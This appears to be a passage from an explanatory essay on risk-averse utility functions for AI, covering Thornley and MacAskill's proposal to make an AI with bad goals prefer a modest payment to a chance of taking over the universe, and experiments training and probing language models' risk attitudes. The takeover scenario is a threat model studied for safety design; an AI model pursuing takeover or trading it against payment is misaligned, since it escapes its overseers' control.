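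Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes an agent of this kind. They want AI systems to value each additional dollar less than the one before, according to

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is the agent's wealth in dollars. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because the agent accepts and refuses the same bets however rich it is. Its purpose is to make an AI system with bad goals easier to pay off. Such a system would prefer a 51% chance of receiving $394 to a 50% chance of taking over the universe. A probability cutoff would make no difference to that choice, because neither chance is small.

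This agent also resists the mugger's promises because its utility can't exceed 1. It won't pay c dollars for any prize whose probability is below 1 − e^(−0.01c), which is about 1/10,000 for a payment of one cent, 1% for a dollar and 63% for $100. It would therefore never pay a cent for a 10^-16 chance of anything. In effect, its cutoff rises smoothly with the price.

It also avoids the trouble with subagents. Forethought points out that the agent satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so it is immune to the usual money pumps. If it would refuse each of several independent gambles separately, it would also refuse them as a package, so facing many choices or having many copies gives it no reason to change its attitude to risk. In Armstrong's coupon worlds, the agent could give a subagent the same utility function as its own and then leave the subagent alone.

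This function has a maximum but no minimum. Suppose the agent has $10,000 and a stranger threatens to take it all. Even if the stranger has only a 10^-16 chance of being able to do so, the agent would pay more than $6,300 to remove the threat. Thornley and MacAskill recognize that such agents care enormously about catastrophes. In one of their examples, an agent that likes blue paperclips and hates red ones gives up a near-certain gain of blue ones, however many, to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. They advise against combining this kind of risk aversion with a goal such as maximizing human welfare without constraints. To protect the agent from threats as well as promises, a designer would also have to put a lower bound on the function.

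### Experiments with language models

Razdan left experiments with different cutoffs and the extension to sequences of choices for future work. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested the alternative based on utility in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. They wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character that included the formula above, then trained two Gemma and two Qwen models to behave as if they were always given such a description. The training used 960 open-ended situations and excluded the type of multiple-choice question used in the main test.

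All four models played the character well when their instructions described it. After training, the Gemma models did almost as well without the description, while the Qwen models improved much less. The researchers then changed the form of the questions, for example by replacing numerical probabilities with words such as "likely". The best-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained directly on multiple-choice questions. With Gemma, the versions trained on multiple-choice questions did as well or better.

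The training didn't give every model the right degree of caution. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every gamble that an agent with the target function would only just accept. All four models also became more likely to prefer immediate rewards. If training can miss the target this badly on ordinary gambles, it seems unlikely to teach a model to distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in two million. A designer who wanted a precise cutoff would probably have to put it in separate software that checks the model's decisions.

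Current models also do not seem to have a consistent cutoff. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 language models how much they would pay to play a St Petersburg game with prizes starting at $2. At the more random of two settings, 26 of them named a finite sum, and the median was $10. Ignoring the improbable prizes could explain these bids, but it does not explain what the models offered when the game was limited to 20 tosses. Of the 28 models, 26 then offered the game's exact expected value, $21, which gives full weight to a prize with a probability of about one in a million. These offers were also higher than the median bid for the unlimited game, although the unlimited game is at least as good.
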